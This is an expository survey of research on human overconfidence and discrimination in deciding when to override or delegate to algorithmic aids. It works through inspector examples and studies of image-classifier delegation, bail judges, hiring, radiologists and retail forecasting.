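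Eva: 800 + 127 − 144 = 783

Frank: 800 + 84 − 108 = 776

The best cut-off is the level of confidence at which an inspector is equally likely to be right or wrong about a disputed part. If zero marks the centre of the curve for misjudged parts and d is the distance between the curves, then:

best cut-off = d/2 + ln(240/140)/d

This gives 1.04 for Eva, whose present cut-off is −0.25, and 1.61 for Frank, whose present cut-off is 0.13.

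| | Eva now | Eva, best cut-off | Frank now | Frank, best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial overrides | 127 | 73 | 84 | 15 |
| Harmful overrides | 144 | 36 | 108 | 13 |
| Correct decisions | 783 | 837 | 776 | 802 |

With a stricter cut-off, Eva does clearly better than the aid. Frank also improves, but almost entirely by giving up overriding, and he ends only two decisions ahead of the aid.

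At her present cut-off, Eva has only about a 20 percent chance of being right. If she overrides whenever she thinks she is more likely right than wrong, she is badly overconfident about these parts. By the same standard, Frank is also overconfident, but less so, because his chance at his cut-off is about 36 percent. Poor discrimination alone would not have taken him below 800, because someone who knows that their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right can simply follow the aid. But it leaves him very little room for error. He could override the aid in only 18 percent of disagreements before he started to lose accuracy, compared with 63 percent for Eva.

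The number of harmful overrides does not show whether overconfidence or poor discrimination caused them. If Eva were somewhat less overconfident and overrode the aid on 45 percent of the parts where she was wrong, she would make 108 harmful overrides, as many as Frank, but 116 beneficial overrides to his 84.

### Remedies and the cost of underconfidence

Eva needs a higher confidence cut-off for overriding the aid. Telling her that she is right in only 37 percent of disagreements might be enough, if it led her to raise her cut-off. The same advice would bring Frank up to the aid's level but hardly beyond it. To do better, he needs information that helps him tell his right answers from his wrong ones, which he could get from a closer look at each part or from training that shows him which defects he tends to miss. Li and Steyvers draw a similar contrast for AI models, whose ability to rank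 correct predictions above incorrect ones usually improves only with changes to their design or training.

Eva could also overcorrect. If she became so cautious that she overrode the aid on only 10 percent of the parts where she was right, she would make 14 beneficial overrides and about 2 harmful ones. She would get 812 parts right, which is more than the aid's 800 but 25 fewer than with her best cut-off. Underconfidence is the safer error here because it cannot take her below 800, while overconfidence could take her down to 700. But the missed gains are harder to notice, because a missed beneficial override looks like ordinary agreement with the aid.

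This trade-off appears in experiments by von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025), reported in *Knowing (not) to know*. Experts could hand prediction tasks to an AI, and explanations of the AI's reasoning lowered their confidence when they saw that it differed from their own. The researchers conclude that explanations can correct overconfidence but may also lower confidence even when people perform well.

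### Telling the faults apart in data

Eva overrides the aid in 71 percent of disagreements and Frank in 51 percent, but these rates don't show who is better at choosing when to override. The share of overrides that are right is not much more informative, at 47 percent for Eva and 44 percent for Frank.

Sorting the overrides by confidence shows the difference. Eva is right in 67 percent of her 109 most confident overrides and in 33 percent of the rest. For Frank, the figures are 48 and 39 percent. Eva felt less sure about most of her harmful overrides, so a stricter confidence cut-off would remove those. Frank's harmful overrides are spread almost evenly across his range of confidence.

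Overconfidence and poor discrimination also have different effects on average confidence. Overconfidence raises it after both right and wrong answers, while poor discrimination brings the two averages closer together. *The Impact of Evidence Reliability on Sensitivity and Bias in Decision Confidence* uses this difference to interpret an experiment on perceptual judgments. When the evidence was strong on average but highly variable, people became less confident after both right and wrong answers. Poorer discrimination should have made them more confident after errors, so the paper attributes the change mainly to bias.

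Low average overconfidence can hide high confidence in wrong answers. In a study of experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, summarised by the CFA Institute (2024), experts were less overconfident than non-experts overall but more confident in their wrong answers. Both findings can hold because experts are wrong less often. Suppose a novice is right half the time and always 65 percent sure, while an expert is right 80 percent of the time, 88 percent sure when right and 75 percent sure when wrong. The novice is overconfident by 15 points and the expert by only about 5, but when the expert is wrong, they will hold to their answer more firmly if an aid disagrees.

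To distinguish the two faults, a study must record each person's unaided answer and confidence, the aid's recommendation, the final decision and the correct answer. Researchers can then calculate the distance between the curves from the override rates for right and wrong answers. This calculation assumes that the curves are equally wide and the cut-off is steady, and researchers can use the confidence ratings to check both assumptions. If someone's ratings separate right answers from wrong ones well but their overrides do not, the problem is how they use their confidence.

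Ratings are also necessary because a low cut-off can have causes other than overconfidence. An inspector might know exactly how often she is right on her own and still override the aid too often because she doesn't treat its disagreement as evidence against her. She might also distrust the aid, or want to contribute. A second confidence rating, taken after the recommendation appears, would help distinguish these cases. If she still feels 70 percent sure after the aid disagrees, she has misjudged her chances. If she overrides when she feels only 30 percent sure, she is doing so for some reason other than believing she is right.

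*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) comes close to this design. It sorts people's initial disagreements with an AI by whether their confidence matched their correctness, and compares the error rates of their final decisions. The two kinds of mismatch, confident but wrong and unsure but right, need separate counts. If we treat overriding as a sign of confidence, Eva and Frank have similar totals, with 157 and 164 mismatches. However, Eva was unsure but right on only 13 parts, while Frank was on 56.

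Even a complete record must include many decisions to compare two people's discrimination reliably. With 200 decisions each, the estimated difference in discrimination between Eva and Frank would be 0.71 with a standard error of about 0.48, which is too uncertain to show that they differ. With 1,000 decisions each, the standard error would fall to about 0.22.

### Following the aid too rarely or in the wrong cases

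*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* proposes a way to divide lost accuracy into two parts without confidence ratings. It uses a hypothetical person who follows the aid in the same share of disagreements as the real person but picks the cases perfectly. The difference between the best possible score and the hypothetical person's score is the reliance loss, which comes from following the aid too often or too rarely. The difference between the hypothetical person's score and the real person's score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the aid in the wrong cases.

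Eva follows the aid in 109 of the 380 disagreements. A perfect chooser who followed it just as rarely would have to override it on 131 parts where it was right, and would score 809 instead of 940. Eva's reliance loss is therefore 131 decisions, and her discrimination loss is 26. For Frank, who follows the aid in 188 disagreements, the losses are 52 and 112. In both cases, the larger loss matches the inspector's main fault.

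However, discrimination loss depends on the cut-off as well as on discrimination. If Eva moved to her best cut-off, her reliance loss would fall to 31, but her discrimination loss would rise to 72, even though her confidence would separate right from wrong answers exactly as well as before. The framework's proponents acknowledge that fixing one loss will probably affect the other, and that discrimination loss can arise from misjudging either the aid or oneself.

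Researchers applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They followed it somewhat too often, but the resulting reliance loss was small compared with the discrimination loss from following it on the wrong questions. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people who were told the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who were shown heatmaps explaining its predictions, but a similar reliance loss. In the third, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the recommendation had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

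The size of the discrimination loss in the first experiment depends partly on the standard of comparison. The main analysis compares people with a decision-maker who effectively knows the outcome of each case, so the loss includes mistakes that no real person could have foreseen. The researchers report that a less demanding standard led to the same conclusions. Both losses also include cases where people followed wrong recommendations, so they do not measure harmful overrides alone.

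### Recent studies that measure both

Few studies since 2024 have measured both how confident people are when working with an aid and how well their confidence distinguishes their correct judgments from their errors. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, Koch (2026) describes the direct evidence as narrow and drawn mostly from logical reasoning, mathematics tutoring and surveys of office workers.

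In the first experiment of *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people answered 20 law school admission questions with ChatGPT, which they had to consult at least once per question. They rated their confidence in each answer and estimated their total score at the end. They got 13.0 right on average, slightly fewer than ChatGPT's 13.7 on its own, but estimated 16.5. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones, and the area under the confidence ROC curve was 0.62. If confidence in right and wrong answers followed equally wide bell curves, the curves would be about 0.43 standard deviations apart, close to Frank's distance. The average participant was thus both overconfident and poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

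People who overestimated their scores more were not noticeably worse or better at discrimination (r = 0.03). This is only weak evidence that the faults are separate, because a typical participant gave 13 right answers and 7 wrong ones, too few to measure one person's discrimination reliably. The resulting noise would hide all but a strong relationship.

Fernandes and colleagues also fitted a model that divides errors in people's estimates of their own scores into bias, which raises or lowers all estimates, and noise, which pulls estimates toward the middle of the scale. They compared their participants with 3,543 people from an earlier study who had answered the same questions without AI. Bias was higher and noise was lower with AI. Under the fitted model, a person without AI who gets 6 right would expect about 9, and one who gets 16 right would expect between 14 and 15. People with the same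 scores who used AI would expect about 9 and 18. The model covers only estimates of total scores, so lower noise does not mean that people knew which of their answers were wrong.

The second experiment offered a bonus for accurate estimates and included a group without AI. Both groups overestimated their scores by about four questions, so overestimation was not specific to people who used AI.

These ratings are for answers people gave after consulting ChatGPT, so they do not show whether confidence in one's own judgment would have identified the beneficial overrides.

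Other studies leave similar gaps:

- *Knowing (not) to know* reports that explanations improved the match between confidence and performance, and partly improved how far confidence varied with performance. Its participants decided whether to hand over a task, not whether to reject a recommendation.
- *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports both measures for a six-question test at the end of an experiment with 704 people. Participants underestimated their scores in every group, and the average ROC area in the groups that used no AI, AI alone, or AI with feedback on their own thinking was between 0.70 and 0.75. More than 40 percent of participants had no ROC area because their answers were all right or all wrong.
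- *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that more confident people gave more accurate answers, and that advice from an AI did not change this relationship. The paper calls its participants "metacognitively calibrated", but such a relationship does not show whether their confidence was too high.
- Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, classified 90.6 percent of 128 people as overconfident when predicting incomes without AI. Their main measure is calibration error, which does not capture discrimination.

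### Difficulty and the top of the scale

One objection to separating the faults is that they tend to occur together. People are usually overconfident on hard tasks and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. *The Impact of Item Difficulty on Judgment of Confidence* describes this hard-easy effect as a general influence of difficulty on confidence judgments. Professionals show it too. In *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, nurses in a realistic simulation were overconfident in hard judgments and underconfident in easy ones, and their ability to tell correct judgments from incorrect ones declined as the task became harder.

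Part of the hard-easy effect comes from how researchers sort the data. *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making* explains that confidence and accuracy diverge when researchers group trials by something the person cannot observe. Suppose an inspector is right on 90 percent of easy parts and 50 percent of hard ones but cannot tell which are which. If she says "70 percent" every time, she is calibrated overall but looks underconfident on easy parts and overconfident on hard ones. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* reproduces the effect with a model that calculates confidence correctly from incomplete information about how strong the evidence is on each trial.

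Sorting by disagreement has the same consequence. The inspector gives her first confidence rating before she sees the aid's answer. If she is 70 percent sure on average, she will look 33 points overconfident in disagreements, where she is right 37 percent of the time, and 20 points underconfident in agreements, where she is right 90 percent of the time. Researchers who use only first ratings could mistake her apparent overconfidence in disagreements for a personality trait. A better test is whether she lowers her confidence enough after seeing that the aid disagrees.

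The objection still has force, because failing to notice difficulty can produce both faults. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 parts are easy for the inspector and 500 are hard, and that the aid is 80 percent accurate on both. This yields the usual 380 disagreements, distributed as follows:

| | She is right | The aid is right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy parts | 90 | 40 |
| Hard parts | 50 | 200 |

If she overrode the aid only on easy parts, she would make 850 correct decisions. She cannot do this if she is equally confident about every part, because her confidence then does not discriminate at all. She will also look overconfident on hard parts. The two problems still have different remedies. Lowering her confidence would stop her overriding and bring her to 800 correct decisions, while learning to recognise hard parts could bring her to 850.

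Overconfidence is a more serious problem when it pushes most ratings to the top of the scale. Suppose Eva reports complete certainty about every disputed part above her present cut-off and gives all the others the same lower rating. Her ROC area for these parts falls from 0.78 to about 0.66, not far above Frank's 0.61. If she still feels surer of some parts than others, only her ratings have lost that information, and asking her to rank the parts would recover it. If she really feels equally certain about all of them, she can't get 837 right by using a stricter cut-off. She gets 783 right if she overrides the aid whenever she feels certain, and 800 if she never overrides it. In that case, her overconfidence has become poor discrimination, and lowering all her ratings by the same amount would not restore the differences between them.

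## Whether people know which cases to hand over

The aid's answer cannot influence an inspector's decision to delegate a part. She has to base that decision on how well she expects herself and the aid to judge the part.

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, studied how people choose which photographs to hand over to an image classifier. They conclude that people delegate badly because they lack "metaknowledge", the ability to assess their own capabilities. The classifier, GoogLeNet Inception v3, dates from the mid-2010s and newer systems have long outperformed it, but the conclusion is about the people who used it.

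### Delegation in both directions

In August 2018 the researchers recruited 449 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person classified 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten labels for each. One group worked alone. A second group could also press a button to pass an image to the classifier. These people knew the classifier's overall accuracy but never saw its answers, and they earned five cents for every correct answer, whether it was theirs or the classifier's.

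The researchers also tested having the classifier delegate to people. The classifier gives each label a score that can be read as the probability that the label is correct. It passed an image to a person if its highest score fell below 71.7 percent, the average accuracy of people working alone.

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the classifier | 74.0% |
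| Classifier alone | 77.0% |
| Classifier that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect allocation of every image | 89.9% |

Being able to delegate raised people's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and they remained significantly less accurate than the classifier. When the classifier did the delegating, only 3 of 146 pairs scored below the classifier alone. The researchers simulated this arrangement afterward, using answers from people who had classified all 100 images. People who received only the images the classifier delegated might tire sooner or try harder.

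Fügener and colleagues measured each image's difficulty by the share of unaided people who classified it correctly. Among images that at least 70 percent got right, people delegated sensibly, and their fitted delegation rate fell from about 18 percent for the hardest to 2 percent for the easiest. Among harder images, the rate stayed between 17 and 19 percent, so people were no more likely to hand over an image that one person in five could classify than one that three in five could.

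### A rule based on certainty

In the second study, 453 people rated their certainty about every image from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. Another was advised to keep the images they rated 4 and hand over the rest. For a third group, the software applied this rule automatically.

People were right more often on images they rated higher. In the first group, they were right on 43 percent of the images they kept with a rating of 1, 52 percent of those rated 2, 68 percent of those rated 3 and 87 percent of those rated 4. Yet a rule based on these ratings achieved little.

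| Group | Images handed over | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free to delegate | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Explaining the rule raised accuracy by 1.9 points, which was not significant. Enforcing it raised accuracy by 2.7 points, which was barely significant (p = 0.048). Neither group did significantly better than the classifier's 77 percent. This is puzzling, because people who are right 87 percent of the time when certain would seem able to beat the classifier by keeping the images they are certain about and handing over the rest.

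### Certainty about the same easy images

The puzzle comes from comparing accuracy on different sets of images. People's 87 percent applies to the images they felt certain about, while the classifier's 77 percent applies to all 100. The classifier's accuracy on the images that people kept follows from the totals. Handed-over images receive the classifier's answer in any case, so only the kept images can make joint accuracy differ from the classifier's own:

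joint accuracy − aid accuracy = share kept × (person's accuracy on kept cases − aid's accuracy on the same cases)

In the group with the enforced rule, the left side is 0.5 points and the share kept is 66.5 percent, so people were less than one point more accurate than the classifier on the images they claimed to be certain about. If they were right on 87 percent of those images, as in the first group, the classifier would have been right on about 86 percent of them and on only about 59 percent of the images they handed over.

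So people seem to have been certain mainly about images that the classifier also got right. The totals and the unaided accuracy from the first study allow a rough estimate of the full pattern, assuming that when people were wrong, they were equally likely to feel certain whether or not the classifier was right.

| Who would be right | Images in 100 | Share on which the person feels certain |
|---|---|---|
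| Both | 59 | 88% |
| Only the classifier | 18 | 31% |
| Only the person | 13 | 47% |
| Neither | 10 | 31% |

Across all images, people would feel certain about 81 percent of their right answers and 31 percent of their wrong ones, which is good discrimination. But most of those right answers were on images that the classifier also got right. On images that only the person or only the classifier got right, people would feel certain about 47 percent of their right answers and 31 percent of their wrong ones. If they kept the cases they felt certain about, they would correctly classify about 6 images that the classifier would get wrong, and misclassify between 5 and 6 that it would get right.

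Other assumptions would change the percentages in the last column but not the near-equality on kept images, which depends only on the reported totals.

A stricter cut-off, with people keeping only the images they felt surest about, would have been safe but might not have helped much, because those images were probably the easiest for the classifier too. The classifier's scores were more useful because they identified images that it was likely to get wrong and a person could often get right. Delegating by those scores raised accuracy by 10 of a possible 13 points.

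### Whether people lack metaknowledge

Fügener and colleagues considered three explanations for poor delegation: people might not know a good strategy, might not want to use the classifier, or might misjudge their own ability. They favour the last. People delegated in line with their own certainty, and they handed over more than twice as many images once they knew the rule. But while their average certainty about an image rose with their average accuracy on it among the easier images, the relationship was flat among the 41 harder ones.

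This evidence is weaker than it looks because it uses averages for each image, while metaknowledge is about whether a particular person feels more certain when she is right. Suppose people were half a point more certain when right than when wrong on every hard image. Average certainty would then rise by half a point as accuracy went from 0 to 100 percent. The estimated rise was 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.38, so the data are compatible with both that gap and no gap. A better test would compare each person's certainty ratings for right and wrong answers within the hard images.

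People also knew that the hard images were hard. Their fitted certainty was between 2.7 and 2.9 for these images and 3.9 for the easiest ones. They may have been unable to tell which of the hard images they had got right, but that is a narrower failing than not knowing their own capabilities.

A person who knew exactly which images she would get right could keep those, hand over the rest and reach the maximum of 89.9 percent without knowing anything about the classifier. A person with imperfect self-knowledge also needs to know how well the classifier does on the images she is unsure about, which she cannot infer from its overall accuracy. Part of what Fügener and colleagues attribute to poor self-knowledge could therefore come from not knowing the classifier's strengths and weaknesses.

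The evidence that people were willing to use the classifier is also mixed. People in the two groups with a rule handed over about a third of the images. People who were free to choose handed over only 13 percent, so they probably kept more than half of the images they were unsure about. The researchers also suspect that some people under the enforced rule reported a certainty of 4 to keep the software from taking an image. That looks like a preference for giving the answer oneself, similar to the wish to contribute that Wiczorek and Meyer proposed.

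### Feedback and blurred images

In a third study, of 289 people in February 2021, participants did not delegate better when they saw their own answer, the classifier's answer and the correct one after every image. Accuracy was 54.4 percent with feedback and 53.4 percent without, and both groups handed over about 12 percent of images.

Fügener and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to careless work during the pandemic, which limits what the study can show about feedback. The classifier was right 77 percent of the time, so the average participant would have gained more than 20 points by handing over every image, which requires no ability to tell one from another. Yet half of the participants in each group handed over at most one image in 100. Inattention or a preference for doing the task oneself would explain this better than a poor ability to tell cases apart, which is the explanation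 Fügener and colleagues give.

The fourth study reduced the resolution of the images to make the task harder than the one the classifier had learned. The classifier's accuracy fell to 54 percent, while people's accuracy was 48.1 percent alone and 51.2 percent when they could delegate. When the classifier delegated to people, joint accuracy reached about 63 percent at the best threshold, so the classifier's scores remained useful even though its answers were much less accurate.

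### Experts and knowledge of the aid

Professional experience does not seem to solve the problem. In the first experiment in *Knowing (not) to know*, 149 German estate agents each predicted the asking prices of four apartments and could hand any of them to an AI. A prediction counted as accurate if it came within 10 percent of the real price. Agents who saw no explanation of the AI expected to be accurate 54 percent of the time but were accurate 11 percent.

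On average, these agents expected the AI to do better than themselves, at 64 percent, but they kept 59 percent of the apartments whose details they had seen. Agents who saw explanations were less overconfident and delegated more, but even their average error was about €184,000. The AI alone would have averaged an error of about €114,000, and perfect allocation would have reduced it only to about €92,000. Because the AI was so much better at this task, agents could lose far more by keeping the wrong apartments than they could gain by selecting carefully.

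Knowing more about AI may change how people delegate without making them better at judging their own ability. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) cites a study by Pinski and colleagues in which people who knew more about AI delegated more consistently with their own assessments. The Mechanical Turk workers were already fairly consistent, but their consistency helped them little.

Other researchers have told people where the aid is strong and weak. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) found that information about the AI and the task significantly improved joint performance. *Believing vs. Achieving* (Spitzer and Holstein, 2026) gives some idea of how people use such information. In this experiment, 240 people each decided which of 12 cases to hand over to an AI that was 77 percent accurate. The task was to say whether someone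 earned more than $50,000 a year. Some participants saw charts of how income varied with age, education, occupation and working hours, some saw charts of how the AI's accuracy varied with the same factors, and some saw both or neither.

Before starting, participants rated how capable they and the AI were in general, then rated how well suited each was to every case. Their ratings of themselves varied more from case to case than their ratings of the AI, with average standard deviations of 11.6 and 8.4 points. This is consistent with people having some sense of which cases are hard for them but a vaguer sense of which are hard for the aid. The charts strengthened the link between these case-by-case ratings and which cases people handed over, but the variation in ratings affected delegation more than it affected joint performance.

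Spitzer and Holstein describe participants' case-by-case judgments of themselves as well calibrated because they matched, on average, the general ratings given beforehand. This match shows only that participants were consistent, because both figures are opinions rather than measures of accuracy. Spitzer and Holstein also report an "AI optimism" bias because, without charts, people rated the AI at 65 percent in general but 75 percent on individual cases. If these ratings can stand for expected accuracy, the 75 percent figure was closer to the AI's actual accuracy.

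Information about each case may be more useful than a general description. In *Enhancing AI Use*, people divided 100 images between themselves and an AI. Some saw how certain the AI was about each image before deciding whether to hand it over, and some saw afterward whether the AI had been right. People who saw neither handed over 19.5 percent of images. Showing the AI's certainty raised this to 25 percent, showing outcomes alone lowered it to 17.5 percent, and showing both raised it to about 29 percent. Only showing both improved joint performance. Showing outcomes alone made delegation significantly less effective, perhaps because people noticed the AI's mistakes but could not predict the next one.

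The extra benefit of combining the two was statistically significant in the second 50 images but not in the first 50. *Enhancing AI Use* suggests that people may need time to learn how the AI behaves, but the estimates for the two halves are imprecise and do not clearly differ.

People may also delegate better when the aid's weaknesses are easy to recognise. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied 23 people who played 24 question-answering games with 16 AI agents. The agents outperformed the human teams, but people and agents together did better still. The researchers included questions that exploited known weaknesses of AI, so people and agents differed consistently in what they could answer. An aid's mistakes may be much harder to predict in ordinary work, and a study of 23 people provides little evidence about how individual players chose.

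## How well experts override in courts, hiring, medicine and retail

Experts at work often have information about a case that an aid lacks. A manager has interviewed the applicant, and a doctor has read the patient's notes. Economists call this private information, and it is the main argument for letting professionals override an algorithm. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two further reasons: errors in the data and unusual cases that make a rule unreliable. People in laboratory studies mostly get the same pictures as the aid, so they have less to add than a judge or doctor might.

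### Outcomes that nobody observes

A bail judge decides whether an arrested person goes home or stays in jail until trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 of these judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The law there directs judges to release most defendants while limiting misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest). For each defendant, the judge receives a report with risk scores and a recommendation.

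The algorithm recommended release in 84 percent of the 37,855 cases and detention in the rest. Judges overrode 18 percent of its recommendations. They released 54 percent of the defendants it would have detained and detained 12 percent of those it would have released, in some cases by setting bail that the defendant did not pay. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges overrode another pretrial tool more often, following its recommendations 70 percent of the time.

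Courts and employers can observe outcomes only for the people they release or hire, which is known as the selective-labels problem. If a judge detains a defendant against an algorithm's advice, nobody can check whether the defendant would have come back to court, so no record can show that the override was harmful. Releases against advice do leave a record, but it is easy to misread. Defendants whom judges released against advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than those they released in line with it. The algorithm had already rated the first group as riskier, so the gap does not show that releasing them was a mistake.

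Angelova and colleagues got around this problem because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the judges faced similar defendants. Suppose one judge releases 80 percent of defendants and 10 percent of those commit misconduct, while another releases 90 percent and 11 percent do. Extending a straight line through these two points to a release rate of 100 percent gives an estimate that 12 percent of defendants would commit misconduct if everyone were released. The researchers fitted such a line across all 62 judges for each of a range of risk scores, using only defendants at or below that score, to estimate the misconduct rate if the algorithm had chosen whom to release.

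They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm's designers but ranks defendants in the same order will match the algorithm, so only a different ranking can make her perform better or worse than it. The method therefore separates skill from leniency, much as d′ separates sensitivity from the criterion.

Judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's at the same release rates. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 percent did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. Of the defendants they released, 15.9 percent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if they had released everyone.

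The comparison with chance is weaker than the comparison with the algorithm. The standard error is 14 points for the 69 percent figure and 1 point for the 14.7 percent estimate. In a version of the analysis that extrapolated less, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

Employers face the same problem because they never learn how a rejected applicant would have worked out. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. An earlier version of the paper reports that testing increased the time new workers stayed in the job by about 15 percent.

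Managers could still hire against the test's recommendation. They might make many exceptions because they are well informed, which should lead to better hires, or because they are prejudiced, which should lead to worse ones. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who appeared to make more exceptions had worse hires on average. Their exceptions therefore seem to have done more harm than good overall, although some may have been sound. Because this compares managers with one another, it does not directly show how each would have done by always following the test.

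### What the better judges did differently

About 10 percent of the bail judges outperformed the algorithm. Luck alone is unlikely to explain this, because judges' results in the first and second halves of their cases correlated at 0.64 after adjustment for statistical noise. Years of experience, gender, race and political affiliation did not predict who did well. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

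The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify which judges make up the 10 percent. Angelova and colleagues therefore called a judge "high-skill" if the estimated probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent. This generous definition probably includes some judges who did worse. Still, the high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

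High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants. To find out what separated the two groups, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts that the algorithm uses. High-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions. Low-skill judges did worse than theirs, so they would have made better decisions by applying their own usual pattern consistently.

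The report on each defendant contains facts that the algorithm ignores, and judges generally use it to decide before the hearing. Low-skill judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither predicts misconduct well. They also gave too little weight to aggravating factors in the report, such as a threat to the community, which do predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

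Low-skill judges also seem to have reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. Their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. High-skill judges' release rate hardly changed after such cases. However, each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

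These predictable habits in using the recorded facts account for only about 1 of the 3.5 points by which low-skill judges fell short, and for almost none of the high-skill judges' advantage. Some of that advantage may not come from better predictions. High-skill judges required drug or alcohol treatment and similar conditions 9 points more often, and supervision 13 points more often. If these conditions prevent misconduct, they explain part of the judges' success, and the comparison with the algorithm cannot separate their effect from that of choosing whom to release. *Man and machine* treats the evidence that the better judges picked out more relevant information as only suggestive, because the study had just 62 judges.

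### How radiologists weigh their own reading

A controlled experiment can avoid selective labels by using cases that already have an established answer. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. Five experienced specialists had assessed all 324 patients, and their average judgment served as the correct answer.

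The radiologists read some X-rays with an AI's predictions and some without. They saw the clinical history, including the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, for only some patients. The AI used only the image, so the researchers could control whether the radiologists had information the AI lacked.

The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not on average, even though they were more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. The benefit of the history may be somewhat overstated, because the specialists whose answers were used to score the diagnoses had read it too. Anything in the history that influenced the specialists would bring the radiologists' answers closer to theirs, whether or not it pointed to the true diagnosis.

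There is no simple override rate in this study, because the AI gave a probability for each condition and no recommendation. The radiologists also stated probabilities, which allowed the researchers to estimate how much weight they gave to each source:

log(stated odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is if the patient has the condition than if not. The radiologist's own odds are the odds of the condition that their reading justifies without the AI. An ideal reader would give both a weight of 1, after allowing for any overlap between them. The radiologists' weight on the AI's evidence (b) was smaller than their weight on their own odds (d), so they gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. Distrust is unlikely to be the main reason, since only 16 percent said they thought the AI was inaccurate.

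The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 60 percent, or odds of 3 to 2, and the AI's prediction is three times as likely for a healthy patient as for a sick one. If the prediction were independent of her reading, she should divide her odds by 3, which gives 1 to 2, or 33 percent.

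But suppose the AI is mostly picking up a feature she has already taken into account, so she should divide her odds by only 1.25. The probability that her diagnosis is right is then 55 percent, so she should keep it. If she instead treats the AI as independent but gives it half weight (b = 0.5 and d = 1), she ends up at 46 percent and drops it.

Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight would, by itself, only waste some of its benefit, but ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and her own can leave a radiologist worse off than she would be without the AI. In the experiment, assistance helped when radiologists were uncertain and did harm when they were confident. This suggests that their confidence was somewhat informative and that they were often better off keeping a confident reading. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine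 the AI's predictions with their own information properly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its predictions.

### Retail products on which overrides pay

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report a more direct test of overriding, in which a car-parts retailer let merchants override an algorithm in some cases but not in others. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones. A plausible reason is that an algorithm has little sales history for new products.

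*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a second experiment, at a spare-parts chain that used an algorithm to manage the stock of 17,476 products. The algorithm used automatic demand forecasts for some products, while for others, 24 merchants could change the forecasts before the algorithm used them. Allowing changes raised profits by 4.92 percent on average.

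About two-thirds of this gain came from the tenth of products with the highest gross margins, and nearly all of it came from the top fifth. In three of the lower tenths, overrides reduced profits, although the evidence for one was weak. Yet among established products, the merchants changed forecasts almost as often for low-margin products (79 percent) as for high-margin ones (82 percent), although their changes to the high-margin ones were somewhat larger.

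Even a well-informed override can make a forecast worse. Suppose a shop will sell 100 units of a part and the algorithm forecasts 90. A merchant correctly suspects that this is too low and adds 25. Her forecast of 115 is off by 15, while the algorithm's was off by 10. Kesavan and colleagues separate the benefit of overrides from the noise they add:

change in error variance = variance of the overrides + 2 × covariance of the overrides with the algorithm's errors

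The covariance is negative if merchants tend to raise forecasts that are too low and reduce those that are too high. The variance of the overrides was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so overriding reduced the error variance by about 1,770. Kesavan and colleagues treat this as a sign that merchants had useful private information. But merchants could have achieved some of this reduction without private information, by moving unusually high or low forecasts closer to ordinary levels.

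The two experiments' results may differ because merchants in the first could override the tool's decisions, while those in the second changed only the forecasts, which the algorithm still turned into stock levels. The retailers' algorithms and merchants may also have differed in quality.

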